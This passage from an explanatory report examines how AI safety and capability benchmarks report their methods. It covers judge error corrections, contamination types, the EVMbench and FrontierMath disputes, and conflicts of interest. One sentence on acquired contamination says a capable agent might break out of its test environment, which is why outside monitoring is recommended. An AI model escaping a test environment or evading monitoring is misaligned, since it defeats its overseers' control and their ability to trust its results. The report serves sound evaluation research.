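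Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they fail to cover. (The paper's phrase is "the risks they uncover", but the passage is about documenting blind spots.) Such a statement matters because 170 of the benchmarks test only familiar risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. A model that resists every prompt on the list may still comply with a harmful request over a long conversation, and a reader who doesn't know that the benchmark excludes long conversations could easily assume the score covers them.

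Yu and colleagues also point out that a benchmark rate does not measure the chance of harm in real use. They propose multiplying the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in practice. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 4.9% of test prompts on hate and toxicity and 15.2% of those on sexual content, about three times the rate. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual requests were about 42 times as common as hateful ones. The formula therefore gives about 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 for hate and about 900 per 100,000 for sexual content. (The paper's table gives 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.) The method makes the doubtful assumption that real requests resemble the test prompts, but it shows that refusal rates alone are a poor guide to exposure.

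Safety benchmarks also typically report a single figure with no margin of error, an omission that is common across the wider field. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Suppose a second model gave harmful answers to 13% of the same 500 prompts. The first model looks safer, but if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no difference. Readers can calculate a missing interval from the published rates if the paper also gives the number of prompts, so this omission is easier to repair than most.

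A missing definition is harder to fix. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the sample, for often measuring things like "harmlessness" that people disagree about. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coded 46 of the papers and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a variant of kappa.

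### How a judge's mistakes change the score

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used an LLM judge, but most tested skills that a program can grade by matching answers. It is much harder to determine by matching whether a free-form reply is harmful, so many safety evaluations use an LLM judge, and the judge's mistakes directly affect the published rate.

The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, given earlier, starts from the true rate of harmful answers and gives the rate that a judge will report. Readers have the reported rate and need to go the other way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating rates with imperfect tests, such as medical screening:

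true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the judge would raise on a model that never gave a harmful answer. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the rate at which the judge flags harmful answers minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both equally often.

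If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 10% implies a true rate of 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99, the same observed rate implies a true rate of 0.09 / 0.59, or 15.3%. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if a paper reports only the 10%.

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates of harmful answers and understates high ones, with a threshold that depends on how often it makes each kind of error. For a judge that correctly grades 80% of harmful answers and 95% of harmless ones, the threshold is a true rate of 20%. For one that correctly grades 60% and 99%, it is 2.4%, so that judge makes almost any model with a real problem look safer than it is. False alarms matter most when harmful answers are rare.

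The correction needs estimates of sensitivity and specificity from hand-labelled answers, and these estimates add uncertainty. If people labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, and the results gave a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the method of Lee and colleagues would put a 95% interval of zero to about 13% around the corrected 6.7%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about specificity, so labelling more harmless answers would narrow the interval more than running more prompts. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten answers of each kind, to see which type of label is more useful.

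### When the correction fails

The correction divides by J, so it magnifies errors when the judge is weak. It also goes wrong when testers measure the judge on one model's answers and apply the result to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied both problems on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with an answer key that shows whether the judge was right. He used two judges to grade two small models' answers in mathematics and biology.

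J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. The lowest value was for Mistral Large judging one model's biology answers. Its confidence interval included zero, so those verdicts may have carried no information. The same judge had a J of 0.38 on the other model's biology answers. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

This is capability data, but the same arithmetic applies to safety evaluations. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on one model's answers, and 0.60 and 0.99 on another's, the measured rate of harmful answers can be 10% for both models even though the second gives more than twice as many. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval, before correcting any results. In his simulations, when J differed enough between the models, the corrected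 comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

### Measured errors of safety judges

Attacks on a model's safeguards can produce garbled or evasive text that is hard for a judge to grade because it differs from the examples used to validate the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four published safety judges on responses from four open models under five kinds of prompting, ranging from plain harmful requests to automated attacks. People had labelled 6,642 responses for comparison. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, on average.

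To save effort, people labelled only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so that result does not mean that half of all safety verdicts are wrong. The sample leaves out plain refusals, which any judge would get right, and keeps harmless responses that look harmful. A judge's specificity will probably be much lower on this sample than on a model's ordinary output, which makes these error rates unsuitable for the correction formula in a normal test.

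The same labels do give a rough idea of how often StrongREJECT's flags were correct, although the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, since the paper also states that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises. If so, only about 22% of the flagged responses were harmful, even though the labellers counted unworkable instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply.

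False alarms inflate the success rate more when an attack makes many attempts. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and succeeds if the judge flags any response. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, then after 100 attempts per prompt, the judge will have flagged at least one response to about 63% of the prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that judge errors account for a disproportionate share of Best-of-N's apparent success. A high success rate from many attempts may therefore reflect the judge's errors more than the model's behavior, and readers need both the number of attempts and the judge's false-alarm rate to find out.

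Judges also disagree with one another, which adds uncertainty to the results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three LLM judges grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group with which he is affiliated. He varied the judge, the wording of the judge's instructions and other settings, and measured how much each contributed to uncertainty in the final safety score. Differences connected with the choice of judge accounted for 73% of that uncertainty, while the wording of the instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5%.

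An ordinary margin of error treats the judge as fixed and correct, so it leaves out all of this. In Messing's safety data and a second dataset on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included the other sources of error. At that rate, a margin of ±2.6 points on the invented 10% would be between ±5.6 and ±8.8 points. Adding prompts would not fix this, because every new answer goes through the same judge. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The sample had only 36 prompts and three judges, so the exact shares could be quite different elsewhere.

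### Publishing the judge's instructions

An LLM judge's prompt normally contains the definition of "unsafe", so it is the obvious thing to disclose. Readers can learn from it what rule the testers gave the judge, but not whether the judge applied that rule.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 LLM judges a safety policy and then changed it, for example by declaring that sexual content was now acceptable. The judges' verdicts on the affected items broadly did not change as the new policy required, and the judges kept applying the idea of "unsafe" they had acquired in training. They responded more to new facts. When the prompt explained recent slang, their average F1, an accuracy measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, rose by 0.06.

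This is especially a problem for evaluations with an unusual policy. If a test of a medical chatbot permits frank discussion of drug doses, a judge may still mark those answers unsafe, and readers of the published prompt would think it hadn't. Alloula and colleagues mostly had the judges rate users' requests, though they report consistent results for models' replies. Readers can rely on a published prompt only if the paper also compares the judge's verdicts with those of people who followed the same instructions.

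### What papers report about their judges

No one appears to have counted how often safety papers publish the judge's prompt, its version and its agreement with human graders. The closest attempt is *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), which reviews papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and records whether each one shows the exact prompt and checks the judge against people. Because it isn't specific to safety, the rates for safety papers could only be inferred from it. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that broke down the uncertainty from prompt wording and its interaction with other choices, but the sample is small and not all of the benchmarks test safety.

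Individual papers show that fuller reporting is practical. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a capability benchmark for data analysis, publishes the complete judge prompt. It also reports a check in which people regraded 450 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 93.1% of the answers. The paper reports that in the 31 disagreements, the judge accepted 22 wrong answers and rejected nine right ones.

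That breakdown is more useful than the 93.1%. The sample was chosen to include 225 answers that the judge accepted and 225 that it rejected, so about 90% of accepted answers and 4% of rejected ones were correct. If the judge accepts 40% of a new model's answers, a reader can estimate the share that is correct as 0.4 × 0.902 + 0.6 × 0.04, or about 38.5%, assuming that the judge's verdicts are as reliable for that model.

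A high overall agreement figure can also hide lower agreement on some types of question. In *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for dialogue systems that carry out tasks, one author checked 2,880 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94.0% of them. Agreement fell to 81.6% on the most subjective question, whether an unprompted action by the system was helpful. Judging harm is at least as subjective, so safety papers have good reason to report agreement by category. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, reports it this way for 1,000 responses that three people labelled. Agreement was lowest when the prompt disguised its request, both between the judges and the people and among the people themselves. Some of the judges' apparent errors on those prompts may therefore reflect cases with no clear right answer.

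Papers can also overstate a judge's accuracy by checking its decisions one at a time when the results depend on several combined. Some evaluations combine decisions into one label, for example whether the model answered the question, whether the answer was specific and whether it would work. If each of three decisions is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be right only 86% of the time. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) therefore validates the final labels from which it calculates its results. Its six raters were four people, including the first author, and two AI models, and the paper reports the judge's agreement with each group separately. In a combined figure, high agreement with the models could have hidden lower agreement with the people.

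## How often do authors check for contamination and report what they found?

Authors rarely report a full check. In their August 2026 audit, described earlier, Angulo and colleagues found that only two of 38 documents fully reported what the testers had done about direct contamination, meaning test items in the model's training data. None covered all five types of contamination distinguished in the audit. The other types matter because the usual precaution, a private test set, prevents only direct contamination.

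### Five ways for answers to reach a model

Suppose a team writes a private test that asks AI agents to find the security flaws in 100 programs.

Direct contamination occurs if the test itself gets into a model's training data, perhaps because someone on the team uploads it to a public website. Keeping the test private prevents this. Angulo and colleagues also count a paraphrase or translation as direct contamination if keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure.

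Derivative contamination occurs when a model has trained on the material used to build a test. If the team took its 100 flaws from published security reports, a model trained on those reports may reproduce the answers even if the test itself was not in its training data. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because the reports were already public. The team would have to track where its material came from and use unpublished sources, or write questions that no single source answers.

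Temporal contamination can affect even a carefully sourced test. For example, a team might write a test about a security flaw that nobody else knows about, but a year later thieves exploit it and security blogs explain how. A model trained after that may have memorized the explanation. Rechecking the team's sources wouldn't reveal this, because the sources were clean. The remedy is to test a model only on things that became known after its training data ends, though outsiders usually have to take the developer's word for that date.

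That remedy doesn't remove distributional contamination either. Even a flaw discovered last week may follow a pattern so familiar that a model recognises it without analysing the program. Testers can look for this by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as names and numbers, and reporting the score on both versions. Angulo and colleagues admit that this type of contamination is hard to separate from the broader question of whether a test measures what its makers claim.

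Acquired contamination happens when a model finds answers during the test. For example, the repaired program may still be in the project's version history, or a web search may turn up a write-up of the flaw. Precautions about training data can't prevent this, and even a new test is vulnerable if its answers are online. Testers can cut off the network, remove leftover answers from the environment and read the transcripts afterwards. They also need monitoring from outside the test environment, because a capable agent might break out of it.

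Unlike the first four types, which depend on what is in the benchmark and the training data, acquired contamination depends on the particular run, so a benchmark's makers can't rule it out for later users. Whoever publishes the score has to report the network access and the transcript review.

### How contamination can flatter a safety score

Contamination in a test of dangerous skills makes a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is, while contamination in a test of refusals makes it look safer than it is.

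Suppose 30% of the prompts in such a test were also in the model's safety training. The model gives harmful answers to 1% of those prompts and to 12% of the rest.

reported rate = (0.30 × 1%) + (0.70 × 12%) = 0.3% + 8.4% = 8.7%

A system card would report 8.7%, but 12% is a better estimate of how often the model fails on requests it wasn't trained on. The error can also reverse the ranking of two models. A second model that was trained on none of the prompts and failed 10% of them would look worse than the first, although it is safer on new requests.

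Disclosing that the model had practised on 30% of the prompts would help readers a good deal. If they assume that it does no worse on practised prompts than on new ones, its failure rate on new prompts must lie between 8.7% and 12.4% (8.7 / 0.70). Without that disclosure, the same overall rate of 8.7% could come from a model that had practised on 80% of the prompts and failed 39.5% of the new ones. Publishing separate failure rates for practised and new prompts would be better still.

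Contamination is usually harder to judge in safety tests than in capability tests, because developers are supposed to train their models to refuse harmful requests. Angulo and colleagues treat earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score without using the ability the test claims to measure. The same training data could teach a model to refuse requests for nerve agents in any wording, which would make it safer, or only in the wordings it practised, which would make its score misleading. The distributional type of contamination is therefore the hardest to apply to safety tests.

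### What 38 documents disclosed

The audit by Angulo and colleagues covers one capability score per document, so applying its findings to safety scores is an inference. Its rules also excluded contamination checks on any other benchmark in the same document, so a system card could describe a thorough check of a second benchmark and still get a zero.

Both coders excluded three of the 41 documents in the sampling frame, which left 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and seven third-party reports. Each cell in the table below gives the number of documents that fully report an item and, in brackets, the number that mention it at all. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

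| Item | System cards (12) | Benchmark papers (19) | Third-party reports (7) | All (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contamination | 0 (0) | 2 (7) | 0 (1) | 2 (8) |
| Derivative | 0 (0) | 0 (4) | 0 (0) | 0 (4) |
| Temporal | 0 (2) | 3 (3) | 0 (1) | 3 (6) |
| Distributional | 0 (0) | 3 (4) | 0 (0) | 3 (4) |
| Acquired* | 0 (4) | 0 (2) | 1 (2) | 1 (8) |
| Elicitation | 0 (12) | 4 (18) | 1 (5) | 5 (35) |
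| Scores for subgroups of items | 0 (2) | 12 (17) | 3 (3) | 15 (22) |
| Whether anyone can generate fresh items | 0 (0) | 4 (18) | 0 (1) | 4 (19) |

*This applies only to tests in which the model could access something beyond its own weights. Nine system cards, five benchmark papers and seven third-party reports describe such tests.

The rate of full reporting was 5% for direct contamination and 13% for elicitation. All 12 system cards mention elicitation, but none reports it fully.

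Angulo and colleagues registered three predictions before coding began, and only the first held. They predicted that full reporting of elicitation and of the means to generate fresh items would be below 25% in every kind of document. They also expected authors to report direct contamination far more often than the derivative, distributional and acquired types, but authors did not. Finally, they expected system cards to report elicitation more often than benchmark papers. Benchmark papers instead reported it more often, by 21 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 42), though the 12 system cards came from only four organisations.

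They attribute the poor results of system cards to limited space, since one card covers dozens of evaluations and has no room for details about each. That is plausible, though a developer could put those details in an appendix or a linked file.

The coders often disagreed. Across the 29 documents that both coded after a practice round, kappa for the eight items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. In ten of 35 documents, the coders chose different evaluations to score. Carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause, because when one coder rescored five documents, kappa with that coder's earlier scores was 0.84. Both coders were supposed to rescore documents, but time and money ran out.

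How much the coders' disagreements matter varies by item. For derivative contamination, kappa was 0.00 because almost every score was zero, and full reporting would be 0% however the disputes were settled. For acquired contamination, the coders couldn't agree on when the item applied, even after both received the same written clarification. Full reporting could range from 0% to 45% depending on whose scores are used, and the single full report was in a document that one coder had excluded. The published figure of 5% is too uncertain to quote without that range. For direct contamination, the coders gave the same score to 69% of documents, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the scores still suggest that full reporting is uncommon.

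### Earlier counts

Well before the audit, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) called in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* for contamination checks on every benchmark, a public registry of known cases, and a way to flag published papers whose conclusions a contaminated model had compromised. Part of their concern was that a paper testing a hypothesis on a contaminated model might reach a false conclusion, and that other researchers might then reject the correct one.

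A year later, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) provided the first broad count of developers' practices, covering the flagship models of 30 developers. Train-test overlap is the extent to which the test data also appear in the training data, so it corresponds roughly to direct contamination. Nine of the 30 developers disclosed enough for outsiders to interpret the scores. Four of the nine had released their training data, which lets anyone look for overlap. The other five, including OpenAI and Meta, had published overlap figures or described how they filtered test items out. These five made up 19% of the 26 developers that kept their training data private. The paper is inconsistent about whether the nine include three developers that supplied information only after the researchers contacted them.

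The standard for passing was low because Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of a developer's method. The usual method searches the training data for matching strings of text, so it misses paraphrases and translations. GPT-4 passed because OpenAI had published an analysis, even though Zhang and colleagues cite one of OpenAI's claims about the model as misleading. OpenAI had reported no contamination on a set of programming problems, but an outsider then found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the older problems he tried and none of the recent ones.

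Neither study found that developers normally report on contamination. No system card in the 2026 audit mentioned direct contamination, but the contrast with the 2024 figure doesn't show that developers have become more secretive, because the studies used different methods. Zhang and colleagues searched everything a developer had published about a model and gave credit for open training data, whereas the 2026 audit looked at one score in one document.

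Benchmark makers also have a duty to design tests that resist contamination and to warn users about the risk. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, scored 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that 49 of them (88%) failed to address contamination. Many medical benchmarks draw on exam questions and other academic material that has long been public. A language model did the first round of scoring. Three researchers then adjusted its scores and resolved disagreements by discussion, so the model's scores may have influenced their judgments. The researchers used only public papers, code and websites, so a benchmark would also have failed if its team had checked for contamination but not reported it.

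The 88% also differs from the other figures in that it describes the makers of medical benchmarks, most of which test knowledge or clinical skill. The makers of 25 of the 56 benchmarks had not built safety or fairness into the design at all.

### A form that accepts "unknown"

Angulo and colleagues propose that every published score should come with a short, machine-readable form. Its four fields cover scores for subgroups of test items, elicitation, contamination controls, and whether anyone can generate new items by a published procedure. In the third field, the tester marks each of the five types of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable.

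Their worked example is a test in which an AI agent identifies disease-causing genes. Direct contamination is "controlled" because the testers never published the scored items with their answers. Derivative contamination is "not controlled" because the items come from published case reports. Temporal contamination is "unknown" because the only evidence of when a model's training data ends is the developer's statement. The testers marked acquired contamination as "controlled" because they had switched off the network and read the transcripts. The program that checks completed forms flags this entry because nobody had monitored the test environment from outside. Under the form's rules, the entry should be "unknown".

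Testers can enter "unknown" on the form because outside testers cannot inspect a closed model's training data. A tester who does so should give one of three reasons: nobody in the tester's position could find out, the tester could have checked but didn't, or the tester knows and won't say. Checking for distributional or acquired contamination requires only altered test items and the tester's own transcripts, so "unknown" for those types usually means nobody checked. For the other three types, it often means only the developer can answer.

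Testers could enter "unknown" in every field and still claim to be transparent. The checking program warns about such forms but can't reject them. Nobody has yet studied whether testers fill in the form correctly or whether readers understand it. The audit doesn't settle either question, because its coders inferred answers from documents that other people had written without the form.

### EVMbench: old flaws, new models

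A dispute over a cybersecurity benchmark shows what outsiders can work out when a release includes little about contamination. In February 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests how well AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts. Smart contracts are blockchain programs that often control large sums of money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes the flaws as "historical and publicly documented", but its limitations section does not address whether the models might have been trained on descriptions of them.

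OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, compared the dates of the flaws with the models' training cutoffs. Most of the flaws came from public audits in 2024 and 2025. According to the company, the training cutoff was May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so their training data probably included many of the audit reports. This made contamination possible, but OpenZeppelin did not test whether any model had memorised a report or scored higher because of it.

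Angulo and colleagues would call this derivative contamination. The models predate EVMbench, so they cannot have been trained on the benchmark itself, and keeping it secret would have made no difference. OpenAI and Paradigm disabled web access during the test, which prevents agents from looking up the answers. They also marked some files with a canary string, a unique identifier that Reuel and colleagues recommend for keeping test items out of training data. Neither precaution addresses audit reports that a model has already been trained on.

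OpenZeppelin then examined flaws from audits after August 2025, where memorisation was least likely, and disputed four that the benchmark lists as severe. One supposedly lets a trader cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. OpenZeppelin says that the first cancellation erases the owner's address from the order, and that the contract refuses to cancel an order with no owner. If the company is right, an agent loses marks for correctly ignoring this flaw. OpenZeppelin doesn't state how many flaws it reviewed, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

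OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in this dispute. It sells audits, which a benchmark like EVMbench could make seem replaceable, and it ends its critique by promoting its own work on AI security. One disputed flaw is in a contract built on OpenZeppelin's software library, so the company has relevant expertise but also a reason to defend its work. Any competent programmer can check its objections against the code, so its motive matters less than it would if the complaint were vague. OpenAI and Paradigm have interests too. One of OpenAI's models led the exploit results, and Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* advertises an auditing agent that Paradigm built from the benchmark's harness.

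Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have replied publicly to OpenZeppelin's critique, but some of the published numbers have changed. At launch, the accompanying paper listed 120 flaws, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, and The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* cites an exploit rate of 72% from the launch blog post. By July 2026, OpenAI's announcement gave 117 flaws and a rate of 71.0%. It still had its February date, included no correction note, and didn't connect the change to the critique.

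Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, estimated that about 36 of the benchmark's 40 code repositories predate August 2025. They also tested five agent set-ups on 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, by which time developers had finished training the models. Each set-up tried to exploit the vulnerability behind each theft, and all 110 attempts failed.

The drop from about 72% to zero could reflect memorisation, but the new test was also much harder. The agents had to work with a copy of the live blockchain, received no hints and succeeded only if the attack made a profit. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are stricter than EVMbench's. The best score for finding flaws, however, rose from 47.5% on the original benchmark to 65% on the flaws behind the recent thefts. The two sets aren't equally difficult, so the higher score doesn't rule out memorisation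 on EVMbench.

The paper calls its set of thefts "contamination-free", which claims too much. The dates of the thefts rule out a model having read about them, but not distributional contamination, which means familiarity with a pattern. All or nearly all of the agents caught six of the flaws, which were of well-known kinds, and the dates alone can't show whether they did so through familiarity or skill.

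### What outsiders can and cannot detect

Outsiders can sometimes prove contamination by giving a model the start of a benchmark file and checking whether it recites the rest, as Sainz and colleagues report that ChatGPT did with parts of several popular benchmarks. They can also check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the test items than to a shuffled order, which there is no reason to expect unless the file was in its training data. But finding no such evidence does little to rule out contamination. Zhang and colleagues note that some methods work only if the items appeared often enough in training, and that a developer could train a model not to reveal its training data.

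Another approach is to rewrite the questions and see whether the score falls. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, did this for five open models with 200 mathematics problems and 200 science questions from two public benchmarks. They gave each model every original question and two rewrites with the same answer, and calculated:

measured gap = accuracy on originals − average accuracy on rewrites

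A lower score on the rewritten questions could mean that the model had seen the originals, or only that the rewrites were harder to follow. To estimate how much the rewriting itself lowered scores, the researchers wrote 100 questions that had never been public, rewrote them in the same way and measured the gap again.

The study found no detectable advantage for the public wording in any of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. Phi-3-mini, for example, solved 82.0% of the original mathematics problems and 80.3% of the rewrites, a gap of 1.8 points with a margin of error of 3.5. However, the margins of error were wide. Gaps larger than about five points could be ruled out in four combinations, but a gap of 19 or 20 points was still possible in the two least precise ones. The study's rule for declaring a model contaminated was also very cautious. In a sensitivity check, it caught a planted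 ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

Opoku and Banahene then contaminated four models on purpose by training them on 100 of the mathematics problems. Accuracy on the leaked wording rose by 25 points compared with problems they hadn't leaked. It also rose by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. An audit that compares originals with rewrites detects only the difference of six points, so it misses about 76% of the effect. The 95% interval for that share runs from 50% to 113%, and at the upper end the audit would detect nothing.

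The same effect would hide most of the problem in the invented safety test, on the large assumption that gains carry over to rewrites for refusals as they do for mathematics problems. Training on 30% of the prompts cut the failure rate on those prompts from 12% to 1%, a gain of 11 points. If 76% of that gain carried over to rewritten versions of those prompts, the model would fail 3.6% of them. An outsider who rewrote the entire test would measure a failure rate of 9.5%, only slightly above the published 8.7%, and might well conclude that the score was sound, even though the model would still fail on 12% of new requests.

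Some of that carry-over is a benefit in a safety test, because the model will also refuse reworded versions of the requests it was trained to refuse. It doesn't help with requests that the training never covered. An outsider who wants to test how the model handles those needs new prompts on other subjects, preferably prompts that became available after the model's training ended. The best evidence of acquired contamination is in the test transcripts, which outsiders can read only if the tester publishes them.

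## Are conflicts of interest disclosed?

Evaluation reports rarely disclose conflicts of interest. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025 and found that only three gave any details of the evaluators' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. In those three, the details mostly concerned people who supplied human scores for comparison, rather than the team that tested the model.

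Disclosing a conflict of interest is not a confession, since the tie may have had no effect on the result. These ties matter most in AI evaluation:

| Tie | How it could bias a result |
|---|---|
| Employment | Staff who test their employer's model, or a competitor's, have a career interest in the score |
| Funding | A funder may not renew a grant after an embarrassing result |
| Shares | The evaluator gains or loses money as the company's reputation changes |
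| Paid evaluation contracts | The developer is a customer who can take the next job elsewhere |
| Free or early access to models | The developer can withdraw access that the evaluator needs for future work |
| Publication approval | The developer can delay or block findings, or keep its own role secret |
| Commissioned tests | The company that ordered a test may see or influence the questions before its models take it |

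Some conflicts of interest affect evaluators who receive no money. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, so a team that needs access again next year has a reason to stay on good terms. Other conflicts can bias an evaluation against the developer. A company that sells security tools benefits when a test makes a model look dangerous, and so might a charity whose donors worry about AI.

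### Third-party reports scored zero

On Staufer and colleagues' scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information), integrity, the item that covers how evaluators are selected and paid, averaged 0.15. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, 1.15 for the evaluation's methods, and 1.25 for its scope.

No report got full marks for integrity. The three that scored 1 were Cohere's paper on its Aya model and two of Google's papers on Gemini, all first-party. The seven third-party reports, from Apollo Research, METR and government AI institutes, all scored zero. This gap matters for third-party reports because independence is the main reason to trust them over a system card.

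The organisations that scored zero may have had no conflicts of interest. A statement that no developer had paid for the work would presumably have earned a mark, but without one, readers can't tell whether a developer had paid the evaluators. Twelve of the 20 reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background, so other sources of bias are also hard to judge.

Staufer and colleagues chose the reports themselves and used a coarse scale, so small differences between the averages mean little. The newest report in the sample is from February 2025. No newer count of these disclosures appears to exist, and the larger 2026 audit by Angulo and colleagues had no item for conflicts of interest.

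The study also included interviews with ten people who design, write up or study evaluations. One attributed the missing details to a lack of time, or to a belief that the technical description was enough evidence of quality. Several said people currently judge evaluators informally, by reputation. This is little use to a regulator or journalist who has never heard of the evaluator, though it may work in a field where everyone knows everyone.

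Of 21 governance frameworks, which included laws, voluntary standards and company policies, eight called for reporting on integrity and two for reporting on the evaluators' access and resources. Among the six national or regional regulations in that group, only the EU's called for either kind of reporting.

### Industry authors in language research

For benchmark papers, the closest thing to a count comes from natural language processing (NLP), the research field behind language models. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) started with nearly 67,000 papers from the field's main archive and kept 58,687 after removing faulty records. It sorted authors' affiliations by text patterns, such as "GmbH" or "OpenAI" for industry and "University" for academia.

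At least one industry author appeared on 16,226 papers, or 27.65%. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. It was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's most prestigious conferences, and 18% at workshops. About nine in ten of the industry papers were collaborations with authors outside industry, and the other 1,574 had only industry authors.

Bosten and Kleinberg treat any company affiliation as a conflict of interest. This rule is reasonable for a first count, but it includes a Google employee who writes about medieval grammar. It also misses a professor who lists only a university but owns shares in Nvidia, or whose laboratory runs on free credits from OpenAI. The 27.65% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of papers with a conflict that matters to their results.

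The study could count these ties only because authors print their affiliations on the first page, and it did not check whether anyone disclosed funding, shares or consulting work. Many authors probably didn't, because the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences, does not require a conflict-of-interest statement. The same researchers have to provide one when they publish in academic journals. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a short statement or a checkbox to the submission form, which would take almost no effort. The statement seems the better choice, because a checkbox would show readers that a tie exists but not what it is.

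None of this is specific to safety. Many safety benchmarks come from the same mix of university and company researchers, so their papers may well have similar ties, but that is an inference.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented case of a hidden sponsor involves FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The case included several of the ties in the table. FrontierMath measures a capability, so any lesson for safety evaluations is again an inference.

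Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. The first four versions of its paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25% on the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI was at the time giving scores below 2% for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. The fifth version of the paper, which appeared the same day as OpenAI's announcement, included a sentence thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

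The remaining details became public in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The contractor wrote that the mathematicians who created the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to prevent leaks, such as not discussing problems by email. Nobody had systematically told them who was paying. According to The Decoder's summary of the post, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

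Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply under the post. A few days later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for an earlier pilot.

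The two accounts differ on why the mathematicians didn't know. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. According to the later, more precise statement, Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI's control over publication therefore explains why the public didn't know, but the mathematicians didn't know largely because Epoch AI communicated poorly.

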